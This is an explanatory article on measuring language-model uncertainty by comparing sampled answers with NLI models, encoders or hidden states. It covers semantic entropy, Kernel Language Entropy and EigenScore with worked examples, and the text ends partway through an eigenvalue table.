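# Measuring a language model's uncertainty from its hidden states or with a second model

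## What does it mean to measure uncertainty from a model's answers?

Uncertainty quantification for language models means assigning a number to a model's answer, or to the question itself, so that a high number indicates a likely error. Language models produce fluent text whether or not it is true, and researchers call false or unsupported output hallucination. A system with a usable uncertainty score can withhold a doubtful answer, ask the user to clarify the question, or use more computation to answer it.

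One family of methods estimates uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times and checking how well the answers agree. If ten answers are split between Paris, Lyon and Marseille, at most one of the three cities can be right, so the disagreement is a sign that any given answer may be wrong. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so these methods need a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. A second model can read the answers and compare them, or the method can compare vectors that the first model computed internally while generating them.

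Such a score measures how much the answers differ, which is only indirect evidence of error. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, define uncertainty as the dispersion of a model's predictive state, which has no correct value to check against. They distinguish it from confidence, which concerns whether the answer is correct and can be checked against a reference answer. Answers to "Name a city in France" can differ without any being wrong, because the question has many right answers. A model can also give the same false answer every time, with no variation among its answers to signal the error.

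### From tokens to sampled answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, attention heads bring in information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. The layer adds both outputs to the vector it received. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. For a ten-token answer, a model with 32 layers has about 320 hidden states, so a method that needs a single answer vector has to pick one or average several.

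After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next. The probability of a complete answer *y* to a question *x* is therefore a product with one factor per token:

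$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

How much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated depends on how the model picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer each time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, and because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a single different draw can change the rest of the answer. The usual control is the temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before the softmax. For example, if three candidate tokens have raw scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at temperature 2. Very low temperatures make the distribution peaked, and very high ones make it flat. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) warn in their lecture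 notes *Text Generation* that peaked distributions lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text.

The same trade-off affects uncertainty scores. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) drew ten answers per question from OPT, a family of open language models, at several temperatures. Higher temperatures gave more diverse answers, which cover more of the meanings the model might produce, but the answers were less often correct. The scores predicted errors best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. There is no agreed standard for sampling settings. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) drew twenty answers at temperature 1.0 and excluded the least likely tokens.

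### Why token probabilities alone mislead

Since the model computes probabilities anyway, it is tempting to read the uncertainty straight from them and skip the comparison of answers. Hoche and colleagues illustrate the trouble with three possible answers to "What is the capital of France?":

- A1: "The capital of France is Paris."
- A2: "The capital of France is Madrid."
- A3: "It's Paris."

A1 and A3 state the same fact in different words, while A1 and A2 differ in one word and contradict each other. Token probabilities depend on the wording. A1 is longer than A3, and a product of many factors below 1 shrinks quickly. Three tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. Averaging over the length of the answer removes that penalty but not the larger problem, which is that spreading probability over several acceptable ways to begin the sentence raises the token-level score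 just as spreading it over several cities would.

A calculation from Kuhn and colleagues shows the size of the distortion. It uses entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" at the same probability, the entropy of the three strings is still 0.94, even though the model now answers Paris with a total probability of 0.9. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33. Semantic entropy, the method that Kuhn and colleagues introduced, groups answers by meaning in this way.

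### The comparison step and the spread score

Most methods that work from sampled answers share a structure with two parts, which Hoche and colleagues write out explicitly. The first part is a comparison step *s*, which takes two answers to a question and scores how far they agree. Applied to every pair among *N* sampled answers, it fills a matrix *S* with *N* rows and *N* columns:

$$S_{ij} = s(y^{(i)}, y^{(j)} \mid x)$$

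The second part is a spread score *F*, which reduces the matrix to a single number, *U* = *F*(*S*). Hoche and colleagues call the two parts the operator and the aggregator. For the three answers above, a comparison step that outputs 1 for agreement and 0 for conflict should produce this matrix:

| | A1 (Paris) | A2 (Madrid) | A3 (It's Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **A2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
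| **A3** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second part can use many different spread scores. One is the share of pairs that conflict, which here is two out of three. Another comes from sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning and taking the entropy of the group sizes. Here the groups contain two answers and one answer, so the entropy is 0.64. Both scores would be zero if all three answers named Paris. The matrix entries can also be graded values such as 0.8, in which case the spread score is usually computed from the whole matrix, without dividing the answers into separate groups. EigenScore, which uses the model's hidden states, is a score of this kind. Some methods, including the original form of semantic entropy, also use the answers' probabilities in the spread score.

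An error in the comparison step carries through to the final number. If the step wrongly reports a conflict between A1 and A3, the matrix describes three different answers where there are two, and no spread score can tell from the matrix that this is a mistake. Three kinds of comparison step are in common use:

- A natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that reads two texts and outputs whether the first entails, contradicts or is neutral to the second, can test whether each answer entails the other; a large language model with a suitable prompt can act as judge in its place.
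- A sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector so that similar texts lie close together, yields one vector per answer, and the method measures how closely the vectors align.
- The generating model's own hidden states can supply the answer vectors instead, and then no other model has to read the text.

The method of comparing answers also affects the amount of computation. Twenty answers form 190 pairs. An NLI model reads two answers together, so in the worst case it has to process every pair in both directions. A vector-based method computes only one vector per answer, and comparing two vectors then takes little computation.

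### The second model and the grader

An NLI model or sentence encoder used in the comparison step counts as a second model here because it helps compute the uncertainty score. Research papers often use another model to grade answers. To test whether a score predicts errors, researchers need to know which answers were wrong, and for thousands of free-text answers they usually rely on an automatic grader, which compares each answer with a reference answer from the dataset and labels it right or wrong. The grader plays no part in computing the score, and it isn't used once the method is deployed, because there are no reference answers to compare against.

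Hoche and colleagues used an NLI model as the second model for semantic entropy and a much larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as the grader. Kuhn and colleagues also used an NLI model to compare answers, but they graded with a simple formula that counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference, measured by Rouge-L, exceeded 0.3. The two roles are easy to confuse because the same kind of model can fill either. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses an NLI model as the grader to check whether the language model's answer and the reference entail each other.

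Most sampling methods compute one score for the question from all the sampled answers, but the grader labels only one answer. Hoche and colleagues graded the greedy answer, which is not among the twenty answers used to compute the score. They repeated the experiments with a label from a majority vote over the sampled answers and reached the same conclusions.

### AUROC and calibration

Once every answer has an uncertainty score and a right-or-wrong label, researchers can measure how well the scores predict the labels. They usually use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and scores that rank every wrong answer above every right one give 1.

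Suppose a method scores five questions. The model got two of them wrong, with uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each wrong answer can be paired with each right one, which makes six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 outscores all three right ones. The wrong answer at 0.4 outscores two of them and loses to the one at 0.6. Five pairs out of six are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. That happens to be the figure Kuhn and colleagues reported for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. (Their paper words the definition the wrong way round, with the correct answer getting the higher uncertainty. Since they also give 1 as the perfect score, this is evidently a slip.)

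AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying all five scores by 100 would leave it at 0.83. This makes it suitable for methods whose outputs have no natural unit. Researchers also don't have to choose a threshold above which an answer counts as suspect, although anyone who deploys the method still does.

Calibration is a different property. A confidence value is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of correct answers, so that among all answers with a stated confidence of 70%, about 70% are right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the standard measure of the shortfall, the expected calibration error, where *C* is the confidence:

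$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}_C\big[\,|P(\text{correct} \mid C) - C|\,\big]$$

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps. A method can be well calibrated and have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a model is right half the time and reports 99% confidence on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it is very poorly calibrated. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

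Entropy-type scores are not probabilities, so their calibration cannot be checked directly. Huang and colleagues, for example, observed semantic entropy values above 100. Hoche and colleagues reported calibration errors only after using separate data to fit a conversion from scores to confidences. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* and preferred AUROC, because agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values and the confidence that models state in words is often on the wrong scale.

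Token probabilities can achieve a higher AUROC than methods that compare the meanings of several answers. Hoche and colleagues averaged results over 18 combinations of model and dataset, some with text questions and some with questions about images. Token entropy, computed from a single answer, had an average AUROC of 0.640. Semantic entropy with an NLI model, which needs twenty answers and a second model, averaged 0.610. Hoche and colleagues were testing a replacement for the NLI model, so they had an interest in showing its weakness, and other papers report much higher figures for semantic entropy. Still, comparing meanings is worth the extra computation only if the comparison is accurate.

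### White-box and black-box access

Methods also differ in what they need from the generating model. A black-box method needs only the text of the answers, which any commercial service provides. A white-box method reads internal values such as hidden states, so someone has to run the model on their own hardware. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) adds a gray-box category for methods that need limited extra signals, typically token probabilities, which some commercial services expose. Its experiments could include white-box methods for the open model Llama-3 8B but not for GPT-4o-mini, which is available only as a service.

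Researchers apply these labels loosely. Kang and colleagues class semantic entropy as gray-box because the original version weights each meaning by the probabilities of its answers, but a common variant counts how many answers share each meaning, so it needs only the text. They class P(True), a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true, as black-box, although they describe it as using the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False".

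The labels also cover only access to the generating model, not to any other model a method requires. Kuhn and colleagues describe semantic entropy in their abstract as using "only a single model". That is accurate for generating answers, which involves no ensemble of language models. In its original form, semantic entropy takes its weights from the generating model's probabilities, but it uses a separate NLI model, DeBERTa-large, to determine which answers mean the same thing. Other researchers built DeBERTa-large, and Kuhn and colleagues used a version fine-tuned on entailment data.

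## How does a second model measure whether the answers agree?

Semantic entropy is the best-known method of this kind, and most alternatives change one of its steps. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised the formula and tested the method on newer models.

### Semantic entropy step by step

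The language model first answers the question *N* times, typically ten, with random sampling. An NLI model then compares the answers, and two answers count as having the same meaning if each entails the other. The test runs in both directions because entailment often holds in only one. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse. The NLI model's input also includes the question before each answer. "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence.

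The third step sorts the answers into groups. The first answer starts a group, and the algorithm compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group. The new answer joins a group if the two answers entail each other, and starts its own if it matches none. Using one member per group reduces the number of comparisons, but it is only reliable if A means the same as C whenever A means the same as B and B the same as C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that an NLI model's outputs don't strictly follow this rule, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers, but they saw no noticeable harm in practice.

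The last step turns the groups into a number. The original version adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group *c* and rescales the sums so that they total 1:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} \sum_{y \in c'} p(y \mid x)}$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these group probabilities:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

For *p*(*y* | *x*), Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities instead of their product, to avoid penalizing long answers. This makes the rescaling necessary, because two answers in the same group, each with a mean of 0.8, would otherwise give the group a "probability" of 1.6.

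The discrete version ignores token probabilities and counts how many answers fall in each group, *n<sub>c</sub>*:

$$\text{DSE}(x) = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N}\,\log \frac{n_c}{N}$$

This is the black-box version. Both versions are 0 when all answers share one meaning, and neither can exceed log *N* for *N* answers. For ten answers, that limit is 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).

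The 2023 paper printed a different final formula. It averages −log *P*(*c* | *x*) over the groups, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. For a model that answers Paris with probability 0.9 and London with probability 0.1, the average is 1.20, while the entropy is 0.33. The average also has no upper limit, which probably explains how Huang and colleagues observed values above 100. Papers that report "semantic entropy" therefore don't always report the same quantity.

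### Ten answers about iron

*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists ten answers that LLaMA-7B, an open model, gave to the question "where is fe best absorbed in the body". Fe is the chemical symbol for iron, and the reference answer is the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. The model answered "in the liver" twice and "small intestine" five times, with or without "in" and "the". The other three answers were "in the intestines", "fat" and "fatty tissues".

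The discrete entropy of these answers depends on the rule for grouping them:

| Grouping rule | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording only | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.89 |
| Strict: each answer must entail the other | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.36 |
| Loose: roughly the same part of the body | 6, 2, 2 | 0.95 |

The strict rule separates "in the intestines" from "in the small intestine" because the second entails the first but not the reverse. It also separates "fat" from "fatty tissues" if the comparison is literal enough. A human reader would probably merge both pairs. The answers and the entropy formula are the same in every row, so the comparison step alone accounts for the 43% increase from 0.95 to 1.36.

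Farquhar and colleagues report an error of this kind in their experiments. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put the year and the full date in separate groups and wrongly flagged the question. Entropy computed from the wording alone did not flag it, because the three sentences were nearly identical. Separating the answers would have been right if the user had needed the exact day, so no single level of detail is correct for all questions.

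For one experiment, the same team relaxed the rule and counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would group "in the intestines" with "in the small intestine". But it also makes the order of the answers matter more. "In the intestines" is compatible with both "in the small intestine" and "in the large intestine", which are not compatible with each other, so the groups depend on which answer came first.

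### Degrees of similarity instead of groups

Other methods avoid the choice between strict and loose grouping by scoring *how* similar two answers are. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Their method still uses the NLI model, but builds a graph from its labels, with each answer as a node and a weighted link between every pair. The model tests each pair for entailment in both directions, and each test adds 1 to the link's weight for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so the weight ranges from 0 to 2.

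The weights form a matrix *W*. A second matrix *D* has the sum of each row of *W* on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method computes the graph Laplacian *L* = *D* − *W*, and from it the heat kernel:

$$K = e^{-tL}$$

The name comes from physics. If one node of the graph starts out hot and heat flows along the links for a time *t*, the entries of *K* give the amount that reaches each of the other nodes. Answers with strong links soon share their heat, and answers without any connection never do. The method then rescales *K* so that every diagonal entry equals 1/*N*. The eigenvalues λ of the rescaled matrix add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula. The result has the name von Neumann entropy:

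$$\text{KLE}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

If all answers are closely linked, one eigenvalue is near 1 and the entropy is near 0. If no two answers have a link, every eigenvalue is 1/*N* and the entropy is log *N*. The difference from semantic entropy is easiest to see with only two answers. With *t* = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Relation between the two answers | Link weight | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy |
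|---|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| One entails the other, the reverse is neutral | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Neutral in both directions | 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Contradiction in both directions | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

"In the intestines" and "in the small intestine" belong in the second row. Semantic entropy treats them as a full disagreement, and Kernel Language Entropy treats them as a slight one. Kernel Language Entropy needs an extra setting, *t*. If *t* is very large, heat spreads everywhere and the entropy falls to nearly zero for any connected graph. Nikitin and colleagues choose *t* either with labelled data or from plots that show where this drop begins. They also prove that their method reproduces semantic entropy exactly when given a suitable kernel.

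The comparison covered 60 combinations of 12 models and five datasets. Kernel Language Entropy with the heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the combinations, and a higher AUROC than the discrete version of semantic entropy in 77%. Neither Kernel Language Entropy with this kernel nor the discrete version uses token probabilities. The discrete version had a higher AUROC than the original in 70% of the combinations, so using the probabilities was no advantage on this measure. But the original did better than the discrete version in 85% of the combinations on a second measure, the accuracy of the remaining answers when the system refuses the questions it is most uncertain about.

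*Nearest-neighbour entropy* is a simpler graded score, which Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, propose. It takes any function *f* that scores the similarity of two answers:

$$\text{SNNE}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(y^{(i)}, y^{(j)} \mid x)}{\tau}\right)$$

The inner sum measures how similar an answer is to the others. The exponential gives similar answers more weight than dissimilar ones, so one bizarre answer hardly affects the scores of the rest. The constant τ controls the strength of this effect. If *f* has one fixed value for pairs of answers in the same group and minus infinity for all other pairs, the formula can reproduce discrete semantic entropy.

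The function *f* can come from an NLI model or a sentence encoder, but Nguyen and colleagues use Rouge-L by default, so their default method has no second model. Rouge-L is the measure of word overlap that Kuhn and colleagues used for grading. It takes little compute, but its scores can be badly wrong for short answers. With whole-word matching, "in the intestines" scores 0.67 against "in the liver" and only 0.57 against "in the small intestine", because each pair shares only "in the" and the liver answer is shorter.

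### Encoders and models that re-read the answers

A sentence encoder should avoid that particular mistake, since it represents related words by similar vectors. Grewal and colleagues proposed in 2024 to compare answers in this way. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two answer vectors *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two answers' vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It can miss contradictions because answers can have similar vectors just because they share a topic or similar phrasing, and answers that contradict each other often share both.

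SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, checks one answer against other sampled answers. Chen and colleagues ran a version that uses BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by how similar their vectors are in a separate language model. This version's score is 0 when all the answers are identical and rises as they become less similar.

Two examples from Chen and colleagues show both ways in which similarity can differ from agreement. Asked where Canada's Highway of Heroes starts and ends, LLaMA-7B answered Toronto to Ottawa, Ottawa to Toronto, Toronto to Trenton and Toronto to Hamilton. The sentences look alike, and SelfCheckGPT scored them 0.149, below the threshold of 0.168 for a suspected hallucination. Asked from whom the United States won its independence, the model answered "britain", "great britain" and "england". SelfCheckGPT scored these 0.397 and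 raised a false alarm. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and chose the examples themselves, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

A general-purpose language model can also compare the answers. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first answer entails the second, allowing only the replies "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". They preferred it to the smaller DeBERTa for their main experiments because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. P(True) also involves re-reading the answers, but the model that generated them does this, with the sampled answers in its prompt.

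### The evidence that established semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues tested the original method on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage it can see. With a 30-billion-parameter OPT model, the largest they could feasibly run, the method reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Token-level entropy corrected for length reached 0.80 and 0.75, so the improvement was small. Counting the distinct meanings among the ten answers gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the answers had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings for questions the model got wrong and 1.9 for questions it got right.

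The same paper compared the NLI model's judgments with human labels for 300 samples from each dataset. They agreed in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. But at a sampling temperature of 1.5 on CoQA, many answers were jumbles of words from the passage, and the accuracy of the comparison fell to 61%. At that temperature, semantic entropy did worse than length-corrected token entropy.

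In a broader 2024 study in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). They used 400 test questions for each of the 30 pairings of model and dataset. The models had to answer in a full sentence without a supporting passage. The researchers computed the uncertainty score from ten answers generated at temperature 1, and GPT-4 graded a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1.

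Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the wording and 0.698 for P(True), even with up to 20 solved examples in the P(True) prompt. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the original. A supervised baseline, which used logistic regression on the model's final hidden state to predict whether the answer would be correct, averaged 0.687. It did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training.

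This was a weak test of hidden states because the classifier was linear, used only one layer and had only 400 training examples per dataset. (Later work trained similar probes to predict semantic entropy itself.) Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless infer from the comparison that *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample, are a principal category of error. They reason that semantic entropy can detect only confabulations, whereas a supervised classifier could in principle also detect errors that the model repeats consistently, yet semantic entropy still performed better. But a poor classifier would have lost in any case, so the inference is less well supported than the AUROC figures it is based on.

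The figure of 0.790 also doesn't carry over to other set-ups. Farquhar and colleagues found stable averages between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. But when Nikitin and colleagues tested one of the same models, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, on the same five datasets, semantic entropy averaged 0.70, P(True) 0.77 and Kernel Language Entropy 0.79. They compared answers with DeBERTa, where the *Nature* study used GPT-3.5, and graded them with Llama 3 8B instead of GPT-4. For SVAMP, they also gave the model the context of each problem. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of each change, but a weaker comparison step is an obvious candidate for the lower score. Hoche and colleagues, who also used an NLI model, measured an even lower average.

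### Longer answers

Two paragraphs almost never entail each other in full because each contains many claims, so semantic entropy applied to whole paragraphs would put nearly every answer in its own group. Farquhar and colleagues therefore scored each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 little-known people and then list the 150 factual claims in them, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions.

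This procedure had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. It also needed 2,700 extra answers to check 21 biographies. The paper identifies question writing as the main source of errors, since some questions missed the point of the claim. The experiment shows that the procedure can work, but it included only 45 false claims about 21 people, so the procedure's margin over the alternatives is uncertain.

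Nguyen and colleagues found that the problem starts with much shorter texts. In their question-answering tests, answers averaged 4.1 words for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.9 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 2.3 for the older LLaMA 2 7B. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from SQuAD, the rank correlation between the average length of the answers and the number of groups was 0.83. Once all ten answers are in separate groups, discrete semantic entropy is log 10, whether they differ slightly or contradict each other.

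Averaged over five question-answering datasets, nearest-neighbour entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.79 and 0.80 for discrete semantic entropy. For the two LLaMA 2 models, the difference was only between 0.01 and 0.02. Kernel Language Entropy with the heat kernel did no better than discrete semantic entropy on any of the six models tested, which conflicts with the results of Nikitin and colleagues.

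The gap was much wider for one-sentence summaries and email subject lines. Nguyen and colleagues scored these tasks with the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how far average quality improves as the system discards its most uncertain outputs. Random discarding gives 0 and perfect ordering gives 1. With BERTScore as the grader, the results for Phi-3-mini were:

| Method | Summaries and subject lines | Translation |
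|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Kernel Language Entropy (heat kernel) | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Average word overlap between answers | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy with word overlap | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Plain word overlap beat both methods that use an NLI model. Nguyen and colleagues also tried other similarity functions in their own formula. On the summaries, word overlap scored 0.64, an NLI model 0.57, and a sentence encoder with 7 billion parameters 0.56. On translation, the encoder and word overlap tied at 0.75. So the second model did not help on texts of this length. One reason may be that two long sentences with the same content usually share many words, while two short answers may share none. The experiments did not cover answers of several sentences.

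### Estimating entropy from ten answers

Even with a perfect comparison step, ten answers may not include every meaning that the model could produce. The entropy formula gives no weight to the missing meanings, so discrete semantic entropy is too low on average, as McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. For example, suppose the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. If the model has more than four possible meanings, ten answers will miss at least one of them on average.

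Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate the diversity of species in a forest from a limited number of sightings. They look at the species that turned up only once, because many such species suggest that others remain unseen. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of meanings with a single answer, the estimated share of the distribution that the sample covers is

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{N}$$

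The Chao-Shen estimator from ecology uses this coverage to correct the entropy, where *p̂<sub>c</sub>* = *n<sub>c</sub>*/*N* is the observed share of each meaning:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{c} \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_c \log(\hat{C}\hat{p}_c)}{1-(1-\hat{C}\hat{p}_c)^{N}}$$

Multiplying by *Ĉ* lowers the observed shares to leave some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that share appears at least once in *N* answers. Dividing by it gives rare meanings extra weight to compensate for those the sample missed.

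The corrected entropy depends on the grouping even more than the plain entropy does. The strict grouping of the iron answers has three singletons, meanings with only one answer each, so the coverage is 0.7 and the entropy rises from 1.36 to 1.81. The loose grouping has no singletons, and its entropy rises only from 0.95 to 1.03. The gap between the groupings therefore grows from 0.41 to 0.78. An NLI model that splits equivalent answers too readily creates false singletons, and each one increases the correction for unseen meanings.

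McCabe and colleagues modified the estimator by combining the singleton count with a second estimate of the number of meanings, which they derived from how strongly the answers in each pair entail each other. They compared estimators against a reference, semantic entropy computed from 100 answers with token probabilities, which is itself an estimate. Their version came closest to the reference in all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B on BioASQ, its mean squared error was 0.80, compared with 1.68 for the discrete formula.

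A more accurate entropy estimate does not automatically detect errors better. The bias lowers the entropy most for questions with many possible meanings, so removing it can change the order of the questions and therefore the AUROC. Removing an equal bias from every question would change neither. In the tests of McCabe and colleagues, the corrected entropy detected errors better than the other estimates of semantic entropy. Two estimates of the number of meanings did even better, and only one other black-box method was competitive with them. Nearest-neighbour entropy came sixth of ten, although Nguyen and colleagues had found that it outperformed semantic entropy on all six of their models. However, Nguyen and colleagues told the models to reply as briefly as possible, while McCabe and colleagues evaluated full sentences.

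## How does EigenScore compute uncertainty from hidden states?

Every method so far compares answers using their text. EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *INSIDE* (ICLR 2024), instead takes the answer vectors from the generating model's hidden states. It therefore needs white-box access to that model, but no NLI model or sentence encoder.

### The case for using hidden states

A language model writes each token by reducing a vector of several thousand numbers to one choice from its vocabulary. Chen and colleagues argue that this step loses semantic information, so a second model that receives only the finished text measures agreement less precisely. They support the claim that hidden states hold the meaning of a whole sentence by citing Azaria and Mitchell, who in 2023 trained a classifier on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones.

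That evidence doesn't quite justify EigenScore's approach, because a trained classifier can pick out the few numbers in the vector that carry the signal, while EigenScore involves no training and treats all the numbers alike. EigenScore therefore works only if answers with the same meaning have similar vectors overall.

The claim about lost information is also too strong. A model's hidden states depend only on the tokens it has processed, so they are the same whenever it gives the same answer to the same question, and anyone who has the model can recompute them from the text. The generating model may still represent its answers better than a second model does, or with less computation, but only experiments can show whether it does.

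### From ten answers to one number

Chen and colleagues sample *K* = 10 answers at temperature 0.5, drawing each token from the five most probable candidates. For each answer, they keep only the last token's hidden state at the model's middle layer (the choice of layer affects accuracy). This hidden state, the answer vector, consists of *d* = 4,096 numbers, or features, in LLaMA-7B.

The next step subtracts from each vector the average of its own features and then takes the inner product of every pair of vectors:

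$$\Sigma = Z^{\top} J_d\, Z, \qquad J_d = I_d - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}_d\mathbf{1}_d^{\top}$$

The columns of *Z* are the ten answer vectors, and *J<sub>d</sub>* does the subtraction. Σ is a ten-by-ten matrix, with one row and one column for each answer, so it replaces the matrix of pairwise judgments that an NLI model would produce. An entry is near zero if its two vectors are perpendicular and large if they point in the same direction. Unlike cosine similarity, it also grows with the length of the vectors.

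The spread score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues λ, which is the same as the logarithm of the determinant divided by *K*:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

The eigenvalues measure how far the answer vectors extend in *K* perpendicular directions. If all the vectors point the same way, all but one eigenvalue of Σ are zero. The more the vectors differ, the more eigenvalues rise above zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the formula adds α = 0.001 to each diagonal entry of the matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by 0.001. A high EigenScore means the answers are spread out and the model is probably uncertain.

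Two answers are enough to show how this works. Suppose both vectors have length 1 after the subtraction and their cosine similarity is *c*. The eigenvalues are then 1 + *c* and 1 − *c*, plus 0.001 each. With base-10 logarithms, the scores are:

| Cosine similarity | Eigenvalues before adding 0.001 | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | −1.35 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 and 0.01 | −0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 and 0.1 | −0.36 |
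| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.00 |

The score rises by 0.99 as the similarity falls from 1 to 0.9, but by only 0.36 as it falls from 0.9 to 0. Most of the score's range therefore covers the difference between identical and nearly identical answers.

### The iron example in eigenvalues

Chen and colleagues list the eigenvalues for their examples in a table, including those for the ten answers about iron absorption. In another example from the table, LLaMA-7B was asked who has won the most Stanley Cups in ice hockey and replied "the detroit red wings" all ten times. The reference answer is the Montreal Canadiens.

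| Eigenvalue | Iron | Base-10 logarithm | Stanley Cups | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.716 | 0.57 | 5.235 | 0.72 |
| 2nd | 0.434 | −0.36 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 3rd | 0.378 | −0.42 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 4th | 0.175 | −0.76 | 0.001 | −3 |
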